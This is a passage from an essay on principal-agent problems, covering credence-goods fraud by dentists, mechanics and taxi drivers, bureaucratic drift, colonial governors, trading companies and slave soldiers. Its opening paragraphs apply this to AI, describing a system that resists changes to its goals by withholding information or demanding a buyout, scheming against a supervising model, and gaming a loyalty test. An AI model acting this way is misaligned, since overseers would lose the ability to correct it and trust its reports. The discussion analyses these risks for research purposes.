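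They suggest that courts and loss of reputation would be hard to apply to AI, but that shame has a natural counterpart. Developers could build systems that assign a loss to any action they predict people would judge wrong. This amounts to raising c instead of w or p. The idea is appealing because the loss would not depend on anyone's ability to punish the system. Developers would still need a reliable way to instill it, and the two researchers offer a research agenda, not a method.

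They also expect a kind of hold-up problem if systems become able to plan strategically. Developers who discover a mistake in the original goals will want to change them, but a system pursuing those goals has a reason to resist. It might withhold information that would lead to the change, or humans might have to "buy out" the system, as a firm pays a contractor to accept new terms.

Rauba and colleagues apply agency theory to groups of AI systems in which one model supervises the others and divides a task among them. The supervisor doesn't automatically see everything its subordinates have read or done. Even a human who could read all of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, would struggle to infer its intentions. Better technology might reduce the problem, but they doubt it will go away, because close monitoring takes a lot of resources and a supervisor who had to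 check everything would gain little by delegating.

They define scheming as deliberately withholding or distorting relevant information to advance a goal the principal does not share. A system that secretly works against its principal now is a case of hidden action. One that behaves well to win trust it plans to use later is a case of hidden information, as were Lear's elder daughters.

The three researchers propose remedies from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested people produce a good result. A principal can limit what agents are able to do, or reward them for acting well and revealing what they know. These remedies depend on the principal being able to enforce the rules and having something the agent wants, so they are most useful before an agent gains much leverage.

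One such remedy is a test that requires unreliable agents to give up more than reliable ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that asking for human guidance might work this way, if a system with the wrong goals loses more than others do when humans overrule it. But an unreliable agent will accept that loss if the reward is large enough. Suppose a reliable agent must give up something worth 1 to pass the test, and an unreliable one something worth 10. The test will keep the unreliable agent out of a post worth 5 to it, but not out of one worth 50.

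## Professionals and public agencies that know more than those they serve

An agent can gain leverage just by knowing more than the principal. A car owner who can't tell a worn brake pad from a sound one can go to another mechanic, but she doesn't know when she should. In the honesty condition, the penalty remains, but the chance of detection, p, is close to zero.

### Services that buyers cannot judge

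Economists call such services credence goods, a term that Darby and Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Buyers of a credence good can't judge its quality, or whether they needed it, even after receiving it. For example, a patient whose tooth feels fine after a filling can't tell whether it would have felt fine without one.

Sellers can cheat by doing more than the buyer needs (overtreatment), by doing too little to solve the problem (undertreatment), or by billing for work they didn't do (overcharging). Their gains from cheating are a kind of agency rent.

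Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, worked out when market prices alone would keep experts honest. In their model, a mechanic's customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. An expensive repair fixes either problem, while a cheap one fixes only the minor one. Honesty in the model requires at least one of two safeguards. Under "verifiability", the customer can see and prove which repair the mechanic did, perhaps by asking for the old part. Under "liability", the mechanic can't get away with a repair that leaves the problem unsolved.

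Suppose the minor repair costs the mechanic $20 and the major one $100, a quarter of cars need the major one, and a working car is worth $200 to its owner. If owners can verify which repair he made, the mechanic can charge $180 for the minor repair and $260 for the major one. He earns $160 either way, so he has no reason to recommend the wrong repair, and owners pay $200 on average. If he made the major repair more profitable, owners would see from the price list that he would always recommend it. They would pay at most $200 for it, which would leave him only $100 per car. He earns more by making both repairs equally profitable because he then spends nothing on unnecessary repairs.

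If a mechanic is liable but owners can't verify the repair, charging $200 for either repair gives the same result. He gains nothing by exaggerating the problem, and an unnecessary major repair would cost him an extra $80. With neither safeguard, he would do the cheap repair on every car and charge for the expensive one. A quarter of the cars still wouldn't work, and owners who expected this might stop coming.

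The result also requires customers to be alike and to go ahead with the repair after the diagnosis, even if they learn that they will owe $260 to fix a car worth $200 to them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer further assume that an expert who earns the same either way will be honest. In the clerk's inequality, the right prices reduce the gain from cheating, G, to zero, so even the slightest honesty is enough to prevent cheating.

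Not every seller is even that honest. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a large laboratory market in which liability greatly improved the results but verifiability hardly helped. In a follow-up experiment, fewer than a quarter of sellers had the motives that the standard model assumes. Some of the others were generous and some were spiteful, and a spiteful seller may choose the wrong treatment even when it earns him nothing. Liability works whatever the seller's motives, but it is hard to enforce outside the laboratory because patients sometimes stay ill after good treatment and a repaired car may break down for an unrelated reason.

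### Taxis, dentists and computer repairs

For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides in Athens. They traveled in groups of three, taking separate taxis along the same route. One passenger only gave the destination, in Greek. Another added that he didn't know the city, and the third said both things in English. Fares follow the same rules throughout Greece, so a driver could assume any Greek passenger knew them but a foreigner might not.

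Drivers took both Greek-speaking and English-speaking strangers on detours about twice as long as those they took with locals. They overcharged 22% of the English speakers but only 6% of the Greek speakers. This gap is good evidence of deliberate cheating, because a careless driver would overcharge Greeks as often as foreigners. Drivers treated passengers who looked rich about the same as others. Balafoutas and colleagues had suggested in their 2011 working paper that drivers cheated rich-looking passengers more, but that paper covered only 174 rides.

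In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one man to 180 randomly chosen dentists in the canton of Zurich with the same X-ray each time. He had a shallow spot of decay that, under the Swiss Dental Association's binding guidelines, dentists should not fill. Four dentists who advised the researchers each concluded independently that he needed no treatment.

Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended at least one filling. They proposed between one and six, at an average cost of about $550, and named 13 different teeth in total. That spread suggests that some were mistaken, since dentists who only wanted an excuse to bill him would probably have chosen the tooth with the visible decay. But the dentists who recommended fillings could also offer an appointment sooner, within about 6 working days on average, compared with 10 for the others. Gottschalk and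 colleagues think that dentists with free time were creating work for themselves. Another possibility is that bad dentists attract fewer patients and also make more mistakes.

Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) studied computer repair shops in Austria. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review, the average bill was about €70, and it rose by more than 80% when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay. Most of the increase came from unnecessary parts and inflated working hours. The shops had the same knowledge advantage over both groups, but insured customers had less reason to question the bill. In a second Athens experiment, drivers overcharged 37% of passengers who said that their employer would pay, compared with 20% of others.

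The repair study's averages don't show how many shops were honest, but other studies give some idea of how much honesty varies between trades. The last two rows below come from undercover studies by Henry Schneider (2012) and Anagol and colleagues (2017), which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer also review.

| Experts | Standard of good service | How often they met it |
|---|---|---|
| Athens taxi drivers, Greek-speaking passengers | Correct fare | About 94% |
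| Athens taxi drivers, English-speaking passengers | Correct fare | About 78% |
| Athens taxi drivers, all passengers | No detour, even a short one | About 55% |
| Zurich dentists | No unnecessary filling | 72% |
| Car mechanics | No unnecessary repair | Less than half of repairs |
| Indian life insurance agents | Suitable product | As low as 5% |

Balafoutas (2013), in *Don't get taken for a ride*, concludes that most of the Athens taxi drivers gave honest service. The figures for mechanics and insurance agents are much worse, though incompetence may explain part of the difference. A principal estimating how likely an unfamiliar expert is to be honest should therefore start with figures from that expert's own trade, for customers who seemed ignorant.

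### Licenses, second opinions and professional norms

Licensed experts cheated in several of these studies, so a license does not guarantee honesty. Licensing can keep out incompetent people and give the rest a license to lose, but the threat of losing it works only if someone detects the fraud. Athens taxi licenses were valid for life. Evidence on unlicensed experts is scarce. In a study in India by Das and colleagues (2016), summarized by Gottschalk and colleagues, private health care providers without medical qualifications treated patients about as well as public ones because they made more effort. But 70% of the providers gave some unnecessary treatment.

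Second opinions reduced overtreatment in the laboratory, but the prospect of one had no clear effect on the Zurich dentists. On half of his visits, the patient mentioned that he had sent his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice and was waiting for an answer. Dentists recommended fillings on 27% of those visits and 29% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Perhaps they expected him to trust the dentist who had examined him in person.

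A principal can also hire one expert to diagnose and another to treat, so that the first gains nothing by exaggerating. In a laboratory experiment, this reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall benefit was not statistically significant.

Professionals gain a reputation only for what their customers can see. Schneider's undercover customer told some garages he was new in town and looking for a regular mechanic, and others that he was about to move away. Garages that hoped for repeat business charged 37% less for the diagnosis, but their repairs were no better.

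Professional norms instead raise the moral cost of cheating, c, which doesn't depend on detection. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite experiments which found that medical students cared more about patients than other students did, and that sellers cheated less after making an unenforceable promise. However, the medical students may have been more caring before they chose medicine. Training can also teach bad habits. In another laboratory experiment, professional car mechanics were more likely than other participants to sell unnecessary services.

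Swiss dentists must display their price level in the practice, but only 39% of those in the Zurich study did. The dentists who displayed it were about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a filling. Those who followed a small, visible rule therefore also tended to behave better where the patient couldn't check, though this may simply be because more careful dentists do both.

### How agencies drift from the law

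Legislators who hand a technical subject to a public agency are in much the same position as patients. But legislators also disagree with one another, which gives the agency leverage that a dentist lacks.

Bureaucratic drift occurs when an agency's policy gradually departs from what the lawmakers who created the agency intended. The standard account comes from Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). They represent policies as points on a line and assume that each politician prefers policies closer to his or her own position.

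Suppose the line measures how strictly the government regulates air pollution. One chamber of the legislature prefers 3 and the other prefers 6. Existing policy is at 1, so both gain by passing a law at 4. They leave the details to an agency, whose officials prefer 7.

| Policy | Distance from the chamber at 3 | Distance from the chamber at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (before the law) | 2 | 5 |
| 4 (the law as passed) | 1 | 2 |
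| 6 (after drift) | 3 | 0 |
| 7 (what the agency prefers) | 4 | 1 |

If the agency moved policy to 7, both chambers would prefer something lower, such as 5.5, and could pass a new law. So the agency stops at 6. The chamber at 3 wants to restore the original bargain, but even if the agency hides nothing, the chamber at 6 will block any change because it now has exactly what it wants.

The chamber at 3 is now worse off than before the law. If it had foreseen the drift, it would have voted no, and both chambers would have lost a bargain that suited them. A manufacturer that refuses to adapt its factory for fear of a hold-up faces the same problem.

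How far the agency can drift depends on how much its principals disagree. If the chambers preferred 4 and 4.5, the agency could move policy no further than 4.5. If a president preferred 8 and could veto new laws, the agency could reach 7, because he would block any law bringing policy back down. This example leaves out veto overrides. The model also leaves out the time and effort of passing a law. In practice legislators have limited time, so they will tolerate some drift even when they agree.

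### Four remedies and their limits

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that legislators should use procedures to constrain an agency in advance, because punishing it afterward is unreliable. They can require it to publish its proposals, hear from the people affected and justify its decisions with evidence. The groups that supported the original legislative bargain then have time to object before policy changes. Legislators can also favor one side by deciding who has to prove what. But an agency can hear objections and still do what it had planned. Procedures also slow the work that legislators wanted done and mostly help groups that are already well organized.

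**Reporting duties.** An agency that writes its own reports is like a Danish taxpayer with income that nobody else reports. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) pointed out that legislators rely heavily on "fire alarms", complaints from citizens and interest groups. These don't depend on the agency's honesty, but people have to notice that something is wrong, and a patient who doesn't know a filling was unnecessary would not complain about it.

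**Court review.** A court can restore the policy to 4 without the consent of the chamber at 6, which makes court review the most powerful remedy in the example. But judges usually know less about pollution than the agency does, and they may have their own preferences. A court that preferred 5 could move policy there, and the chambers couldn't agree to reverse that either. Agencies may also shift to work that courts interfere with less. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), argue that legal challenges pushed the American auto safety agency away from writing safety standards and toward recalling defective cars.

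Politicians can appoint agency heads who share their views, although the new heads still depend on their staff for information. Appointments also serve whoever holds office now, who may not want what the lawmakers who passed the law wanted. Kenneth Shepsle (1992) called this problem "coalitional drift" and pointed out that protecting an agency from later politicians makes bureaucratic drift easier.

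### Responsive agencies and independent ones

B. Dan Wood and Richard Waterman (1991) tested how well these controls work by tracking inspections, enforcement actions and other outputs of seven federal agencies under Presidents Carter and Reagan. All seven responded to political pressure. Appointments had more effect than budgets, legislation or congressional hearings. But in an earlier study of clean air enforcement, Wood (1988) found that a determined agency with enough resources could do the opposite of what its political superiors wanted.

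Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) describes agencies that politicians chose not to control. Between 1862 and 1928, officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture built reputations for doing things nobody else could do, and won allies among farmers, women's groups, businesses and the press. They then promoted their own programs, such as rural mail delivery, and politicians went along because opposing them would have been politically damaging. The Interior Department had similar legal powers but never gained that kind of independence.

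These findings are compatible because Wood and Waterman measured changes in routine work over months or a few years, while Carpenter followed officials who spent decades changing what politicians were willing to demand. An agency might follow every new appointee's instructions on how many inspections to conduct and still strongly influence the laws that Congress passes. Carpenter's history also suggests that good service can give an agency leverage, because a principal who depends on the agency finds it harder to overrule its decisions.

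### American courts and the president's power to dismiss

Two Supreme Court decisions have changed these controls in the United States. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They may still consider the agency's view, and Congress can still give an agency discretion. In the example, an agency that could once defend 6 as a reasonable reading of the law must now persuade a judge that 6 is the best reading.

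The other decision, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned Rebecca Slaughter, whom President Trump had fired from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for cause, typically "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that on June 29, 2026 the Court struck down this protection for the FTC by six votes to three, overruling a precedent from 1935. The president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition".

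Congress created many of these agencies after the 1935 precedent on the assumption that they would have some independence, as Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Without that independence, a president in the example on the line who prefers 8 can now dismiss officials who would have stopped at 7, then veto any law that would undo the change. A successor who prefers 2 can do the same in the other direction. Policy could swing between 2 and 8 while the law stays at 4, unless a court intervenes. The two decisions work against each other, since one gives presidents more control over agencies and the other gives judges more power to stop what agencies do.

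Congress may find it hard to take back the powers it delegated. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, noted that a president would probably veto a law reclaiming them, so Congress might need a supermajority to override the veto. The Congressional Research Service lists other options, such as requiring a commission to have a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority of votes, before it can act. These rules would limit a president's control but could also prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

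### Disloyalty or honest disagreement

Under the old rule, a president could dismiss an FTC commissioner for neglecting her duty but not for having different views. Trump removed Commissioner Slaughter without cause, citing only policy differences, according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner*. A principal who treats every departure from its wishes as disloyalty will punish agents who disagree with it as well as those who neglect their duty.

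A policy at 6 may have innocent causes. Officials may think that the law, properly read, requires 6. Lawmakers may have written it vaguely because they couldn't agree, and so never have shared a single intention. Or the officials may have learned that the pollution is more dangerous than anyone thought, and both chambers would want stricter rules if they knew. But officials may also know that the bargain was 4 and exploit the deadlock. They may do so for the public's benefit, but Estlund's distinction between expert and boss implies that this doesn't give them the right to decide.

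The Athens experiment suggests how to tell honest disagreement from disloyalty. The drivers revealed their dishonesty by treating passengers differently depending on what the passengers knew. Officials who announce a change, give their reasons and reverse it when told to are probably disagreeing honestly. If they wait until nobody is looking, or describe a major change as a technical adjustment, the principal has good reason to suspect disloyalty.

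However, an official can be open about his views and still disobey. Gifford Pinchot, the head of the Forest Service and one of the independent officials in Carpenter's history, thought that President Taft's administration was giving away public land. In January 1910 he wrote a letter defending two subordinates who had helped to publicize the charges, and a senator read it aloud in the Senate. Pinchot had been open about his views, but Taft dismissed him for insubordination.

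## Governors and trading companies far from their rulers

President Taft dismissed Pinchot the day after the senator read Pinchot's letter aloud. The directors of the English East India Company, which held England's monopoly of trade with Asia, could not remove anyone in India that quickly. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, report that the company's Asian posts were six to eight months' travel from London, so years could pass between a report of misconduct and any punishment.

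Delay weakens the threat of dismissal even when detection is certain. Suppose an official in Bengal begins stealing £1,000 a year, and a colleague reports him the same day. If letters take seven months each way and the directors need a month to decide, he will have stolen £1,250 before he loses his post.

Most officials ran less risk than that, because rulers learned about distant places mainly from the people they had sent there. A distant governor also collected taxes locally and paid soldiers out of them, so the soldiers might depend on him more than on the ruler. Orders arrived long after the situation that prompted them, so insisting on exact obedience would lead to bad decisions. But if a ruler allowed discretion, he couldn't easily tell whether a governor had departed from his orders for a good reason or was just making an excuse.

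### Roman governors and the extortion court

Governors under the Roman Republic commanded troops and judged cases. They drew no salary, and many had borrowed heavily to win the elections that led to a governorship. In 149 BC, Rome set up a permanent court where provincials could sue to recover what a governor had extorted. The provincials had to wait until he left office, then travel to Rome and persuade a jury of senators, many of whom had governed provinces or hoped to.

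In the 120s BC the reformer Gaius Gracchus gave the juries in extortion trials to the equestrians, the wealthy class below the senators, and doubled the amount convicted officials had to repay. But equestrian firms collected taxes in some provinces. In 92 BC an equestrian jury convicted Rutilius Rufus of extortion in Asia, where he had helped restrain the tax collectors. He went to live in Asia, where the people he had supposedly robbed welcomed him.

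The court did sometimes punish the guilty. Cicero prosecuted Gaius Verres, governor of Sicily from 73 to 71 BC, so effectively that Verres fled before the verdict. According to Cicero, Verres had boasted that he would keep his first year's takings, spend the second year's on his defenders and save those of the third and richest year for the jurors. If the story is true, he stole more because he expected to be tried and wanted money for his defence and for bribes.

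### Why Caesar would not give up Gaul

Julius Caesar began a five-year term as governor of provinces on both sides of the Alps in 58 BC, and a later law extended his command. He started with four legions and raised more without waiting for the Senate's permission. By 50 BC he had about ten, and he had used plunder from Gaul to reward his soldiers and buy support in Rome.

Caesar's enemies threatened to prosecute him as soon as he gave up his army. He had forced laws through as consul in 59 BC, and the senator Cato had proposed handing him over to the Germans for attacking them during a truce. No court could try him while he held a command, so he wanted to go straight from Gaul to a second consulship. In December 50 BC the Senate voted 370 to 22 that Caesar and his rival Pompey should disarm, but the presiding consul ignored the vote. Caesar offered to keep only a small part of his command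 until the election, but negotiations failed and he invaded Italy.

Suppose that going home would cost a governor L, and that rebellion would bring him W with probability s and otherwise cost him D. He does better to rebel when

sW − (1 − s)D > −L.

If W is 100, D is 200 and s is one-half, rebellion is worth −50 on average. A governor with nothing to fear at home will give up his command, but one who expects to lose 80 there will rebel. A heavy penalty may deter theft, but it also gives a governor who already faces it a reason to keep his army. This is more dangerous if courts convict the innocent, as they did Rutilius, because then even an honest governor has something to fear.

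Historians disagree about how much the threat of prosecution mattered to Caesar. The biographer Suetonius reports that Caesar, looking at the enemy dead at Pharsalus, said he would have been condemned if he had not turned to his army. Robert Morstein-Marx, in *Caesar's Alleged Fear of Prosecution* (2007), doubts that a trial was Caesar's main worry and stresses his honor and his right to stand for consul. L can include disgrace as well as legal punishment, so the inequality may describe Caesar's position on either view.

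### "I obey but do not comply"

Spanish viceroys in America could lawfully suspend a royal decree that rested on false information or would do serious harm. The viceroy would declare "I obey but do not comply", which accepted the king's authority, and write to Spain to explain his decision.

In 1542 the Spanish crown issued the New Laws, which limited the colonists' control over Indian labor. Officials in Mexico suspended the most unpopular provisions and appealed to Spain. The viceroy of Peru insisted on enforcing them, and in 1546 rebel colonists under Gonzalo Pizarro defeated and killed him. By then the crown had already withdrawn the provision that angered colonists most. John Leddy Phelan's *Authority and Flexibility in the Spanish Imperial Bureaucracy* (1960) argues that suspending laws in this way let officials adapt royal policy to local conditions. In this case, it harmed the Indians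 whom the laws were meant to protect.

The crown also had other sources of information. Each viceroy shared power with a high court whose judges wrote to the king directly, and treasury officials kept separate accounts. At the end of his term an official faced a *residencia*, a public review in which a judge, often his successor, invited complaints from anyone. Witnesses could testify locally, unlike the Sicilians who sued Verres in Rome. But the judge might take a bribe, and an official who expected a fine could steal enough to cover it.

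Then the crown, short of money for its wars, began to sell the posts. It sold treasury offices from 1633, provincial governorships from 1678 and high court judgeships from 1687. A governor who paid more for his post than his whole salary could profit only by extracting money from the people he governed. Jenny Guardado, in *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* (2018), found that governorships of provinces with more to extract sold for higher prices and attracted worse buyers. Selling posts therefore worsened both the selection of governors and their incentives. It also filled the offices that were supposed to supervise them with people who had bought their own posts.

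### Private trade in the East India Company

By 1680 the East India Company had given up trading between Asian ports and left that business to individuals, including its own employees. Captains could carry their own goods between these ports in company ships. Many stayed in Asia far longer than the company wanted, trading for themselves while its cargo waited. The company leased its ships and paid for delays, which may have consumed as much as 36% of a season's profits.

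Captains did not record this misconduct, so Erikson and Bearman inferred it from the ships' routes. They counted a voyage as private trade if it lasted longer than average and doubled back to earlier ports in a circuit of three or more. By that test, 288 of the 1,070 voyages (27%) between 1680 and 1764 were private trade. The share was 66% among captains who already knew four or more of the regions on their route and 26% among those who knew none. This supports the measure, since private traders needed local knowledge, though some of the inexperienced captains it counted may have been slow rather than trading privately.

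The company demanded oaths and bonds, but they had little effect. The first mate Edward Barlow, who later traded privately himself, wrote that everyone's conscience could judge how well they had kept the oath. The company was also less than candid, reporting ships as 499 tons to avoid a rule requiring a chaplain on any ship over 500 tons.

Yet the captains' misconduct helped their employer. They were twice as likely as other captains to find new ports, and they linked regions that had traded little with each other. When Erikson and Bearman removed the private voyages from the records for 1712, 1720 and 1728, the company's Asian network split in two. Removing the same number of other voyages to the same destinations did less damage. Erikson argues in *Between Monopoly and Free Trade* (2014) that letting employees trade for themselves was central to the company's success, because they sought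 out opportunities it would have missed and shared what they learned.

Private trade also gave employees something to lose if they were dismissed. *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* (Hejeebu, 2005) concludes that the company enforced its contracts mainly through private trade and the threat of dismissal, and that salaries and bonds did little. In the honesty condition, the profits of private trade were in effect part of the wage.

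### Conquest without orders

Robert Clive sailed from Madras in 1756 to retake Calcutta for the East India Company from the ruler of Bengal. He recovered the town, then joined a plot among the ruler's own courtiers and defeated him at Plassey in June 1757. Nobody in London had authorized a change of ruler. The new ruler gave Clive £234,000 and later the rent that the company owed on its land around Calcutta, about £27,000 a year, so the company was now paying rent to its own employee. In 1765 Clive obtained for the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which could pay for its armies.

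By 1772 the company could not pay its debts and asked the government for a loan. Parliament attached conditions in the Regulating Act of 1773. The act created a governor-general with authority over the other Indian posts in matters of war, and bound him to the majority vote of a council. It banned senior officials from trading or taking presents, and set very large salaries for them. It also required the directors to share their correspondence from India with ministers.

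The council restrained Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, but it also made governing hard, because three hostile members outvoted him for two years. Officials in Bombay still entered a war with the Marathas, a powerful Indian confederacy, without his consent. After he went home, the House of Commons impeached him for extortion and abuse of power. His trial before the House of Lords lasted from 1788 to 1795. The Lords acquitted him a decade after he had left India, but the trial nearly ruined him financially.

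An act of 1784 declared conquest in India contrary to national policy. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, still conquered large territories there until London replaced him in 1805.

Unauthorized conquest was common elsewhere too. *Inadvertent Expansion* classifies 251 cases in which great powers took territory by force or pressure after 1816. In 55 of them (22%), people on the spot acted without permission from the capital. The share was 38% where the territory had no telegraph station and 8% where it had one. After controlling for the year, distance and other factors, a telegraph station still lowered the likelihood by 23 percentage points, while distance had no detectable effect. Slow communication seems to have mattered more than distance. But the data include only conquests that succeeded, so they can't show how often governments rejected what their agents had seized.

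### Governors who knew the minister

Faster communication helps rulers only if they are willing to act on what they learn. Guo Xu studied 456 governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Some had ties to the minister in London through family, aristocratic rank or an elite school. Ministers changed about every three years, so a governor could gain or lose a connection. Xu could therefore compare the same governor with and without one, which rules out fixed differences in character as an explanation.

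The working-paper version of *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu 2017) found that governors earned 10% more when connected, because they got better colonies, and raised 4% less revenue in the same post. Connected governors also granted more tax exemptions. The published version (Xu 2018) found that the gaps in promotion and performance disappeared after patronage ended, with an independent board overseeing appointments from 1930. Incentive shift explains this well, since a governor with a friend in London had less need to impress him. Lower revenue does not prove theft, however, and some taxpayers presumably welcomed the exemptions.

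### How the Hudson's Bay Company differed

The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in northern Canada from 1670, tried to limit private trade by its employees. Carlos and Nicholas (1990), in *Agency Problems in Early Chartered Companies*, argue that it did so through employment contracts, control systems and a social structure that suited its aims. It paid the head of one post £50 a year in 1690 and recruited many workers from the Orkney Islands. According to a University of Oxford case study, generous yearly rewards also discouraged its chief factors, who ran the posts, from trading on the side.

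Carlos and Nicholas (1993) later built a numerical model of the company and concluded that it controlled its managers. A model fitted to company records may not account for whatever employees kept out of them. *Covenant Servants*, an article in *Manitoba History*, mentions that employees who trapped or traded privately split the proceeds with the company or with the captain of the supply ship. The captain's share suggests that some furs bypassed the company.

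Four companies dealt with private trade differently, and neither tolerance nor prohibition reliably led to success.

| Company | Policy on employees' private trade | What happened to the company |
|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | Directors left trade within Asia to individuals by 1680 | Became the largest commercial interest in Asia by the mid-1700s |
| Dutch East India Company | Directors kept trade within Asia for the company until the 1740s | Declined during the 1700s and dissolved in 1799 |
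| Hudson's Bay Company | Directors discouraged it with rewards and controls | Stayed in the fur business until the 1990s |
| Royal African Company | Directors found it hard to monitor | Lost its monopoly by 1690 and had nearly failed by 1730 |

The type of business may explain some of this. An East India captain who wandered between ports could discover new markets, but a fur trader at a post on the bay had little to discover and could sell his furs in Europe only by getting them onto a ship.

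### Why theft was common and rebellion rare

Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), call such trading companies company-states, because rulers let them wage war, make treaties and administer justice as well as trade. Rulers who lacked the money and officials to expand overseas themselves used the companies to do it. Despite these powers, the companies generally lost their independence to their home governments. Parliament ended the East India Company's rule in 1858, when the company's armies were far larger than Britain's own garrison in India.

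Theft appears to have been far more common than rebellion, although nobody has counted either across all these cases and successful thieves leave few records. More than a quarter of East India voyages show signs of private trade. No Spanish viceroy in almost three centuries, and no governor-general of the company, tried to found his own state. The company's officials came closest in Madras in 1776, when council members arrested the governor, Lord Pigot, in a dispute that involved their private loans to an Indian prince, but even they claimed to act for the company. The directors ordered Pigot's release and reinstatement, but he died in custody before the order arrived.

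Governors and company officials could get rich by theft without breaking with their home country, but rebellion would have lost them much of what they had gone abroad to get. They wanted to retire with estates and titles, which only their own country could give them. They also needed its ships and reinforcements, and their colleagues held separate commissions from the same ruler. The controls that worked best used this dependence. A valuable post gave a governor more to lose if he was dismissed, rival officials sent their own reports, and regular replacement left him little time to build a following. Trials did much less, because they came late and the accused were often rich enough to influence them.

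Roman governors rebelled more often than Spanish viceroys. Caesar did, and in AD 69 commanders from Germany and Judaea each seized the throne. They had large armies that depended on them for rewards, and they could march on the capital. Caesar's southernmost province bordered Italy. A viceroy in Mexico who defeated every force in the colony would still have been an ocean away from Madrid. In 1642 the crown suspected the viceroy there, the Duke of Escalona, of disloyalty because he was related to the leader of a revolt in Portugal. A bishop with secret royal orders took over his palace at night, and Escalona returned to Spain to clear his name.

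## Slave soldiers and eunuchs chosen for loyalty

Unlike the king of Spain's viceroys, who were an ocean away, palace guards were close enough to threaten the ruler they served. Many rulers therefore filled the guard with slaves bought as boys and brought up to be loyal. Pipes (2000), in *Military Slaves*, estimates that perhaps four-fifths of all Muslim dynasties made regular use of slave soldiers, from the early ninth century to the early nineteenth. For similar reasons, Chinese and Byzantine emperors relied on eunuchs, castrated men who served in the palace.

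### How rulers tried to produce loyalty

*Slave Soldiers and Islam* (Pipes, 1981) describes how rulers chose and trained slave soldiers. Rulers wanted foreign boys of about twelve, old enough to have learned their own people's way of fighting but young enough to mold. Most arrived without knowing the local language and could turn only to their master and one another. Over five to eight years they converted to Islam, practiced riding and fighting, and learned the manners of the court. They then became full-time soldiers on the ruler's payroll. Many also gained legal freedom, but this changed little because they stayed in the same service.

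The alternatives to slave soldiers and eunuchs had obvious dangers. A nobleman had land and armed followers, a brother or son could claim the throne, and mercenaries could go home or join whoever paid more. The eleventh-century vizier Nizam al-Mulk quoted a poet who said that "one obedient slave is better than three hundred sons", because sons want their father to die. A ruler who trained his own servants could also hope to avoid the usual choice between loyalty and competence.

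Rulers tried to stop these servants from founding families that might rival their own. Eunuchs could not father sons, and Ottoman sultans at first forbade their slave infantry to marry. In Egypt a slave soldier's sons were free Muslims from birth, so they could not normally join their father's corps, which the historian David Ayalon called a non-hereditary nobility.

In the honesty condition, these measures lower the soldier's outside option, u, because he has no home or family to go back to. They are also meant to raise c, his moral reluctance to betray the man who brought him up.

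### The caliphs' Turkish guards

Al-Mu'tasim, who became caliph in 833, had seen soldiers abandon his brother al-Amin in a civil war. History Today's *Masters and Mamluks* presents his slave army as his response to their desertion. He acquired thousands of Turks from Central Asia and in 836 moved with them from Baghdad to a new capital at Samarra. The move separated the guards from the people of Baghdad, with whom they had clashed, but it also left later caliphs with few other troops nearby.

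The Turks served al-Mu'tasim until his death. When his son al-Wathiq died in 847 without naming an heir, Turkish officers helped choose the next caliph, al-Mutawakkil. He then tried to reduce their power. He ordered the seizure of estates belonging to the general Wasif, and he humiliated his own eldest son while favoring a younger one. In December 861 Turkish guards killed him, and the eldest son took the throne.

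The new caliph died six months later. The officers chose al-Musta'in to succeed him, but they quarreled, and in 865 he fled to Baghdad with some of them. The troops who stayed in Samarra proclaimed a rival, al-Mu'tazz, and won the civil war that followed. By then the generals could not control their men, who killed Wasif in 867 during a dispute over pay. When al-Mu'tazz ran out of money in 869, the soldiers deposed him and he died in custody. They killed his successor in 870. Order returned under the next caliph, whose brother had close ties to the leading Turkish general and took charge of the army.

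These guards are an imperfect test of how upbringing affects loyalty. Wasif was already working as an armorer in Baghdad when al-Mu'tasim bought him. The historian Matthew Gordon notes that Étienne de la Vaissière disputes whether the first troops at Samarra were slaves at all. Al-Fath ibn Khaqan had a background closer to the ideal, although he was a Turkish general's son and not a slave. Al-Mu'tasim adopted him at seven and raised him in the palace alongside al-Mutawakkil. Al-Fath died trying to protect al-Mutawakkil on the night the caliph was murdered.

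### The Mamluks of Egypt

Al-Salih Ayyub, sultan of Egypt from 1240, bought about a thousand Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea and housed them on an island in the Nile. They were called mamluks, from an Arabic word meaning "owned". He died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and his mamluks helped to defeat the invaders. His son Turanshah then arrived from a distant post, gave high offices to his own followers and threatened his father's officers, who killed him on May 2, 1250.

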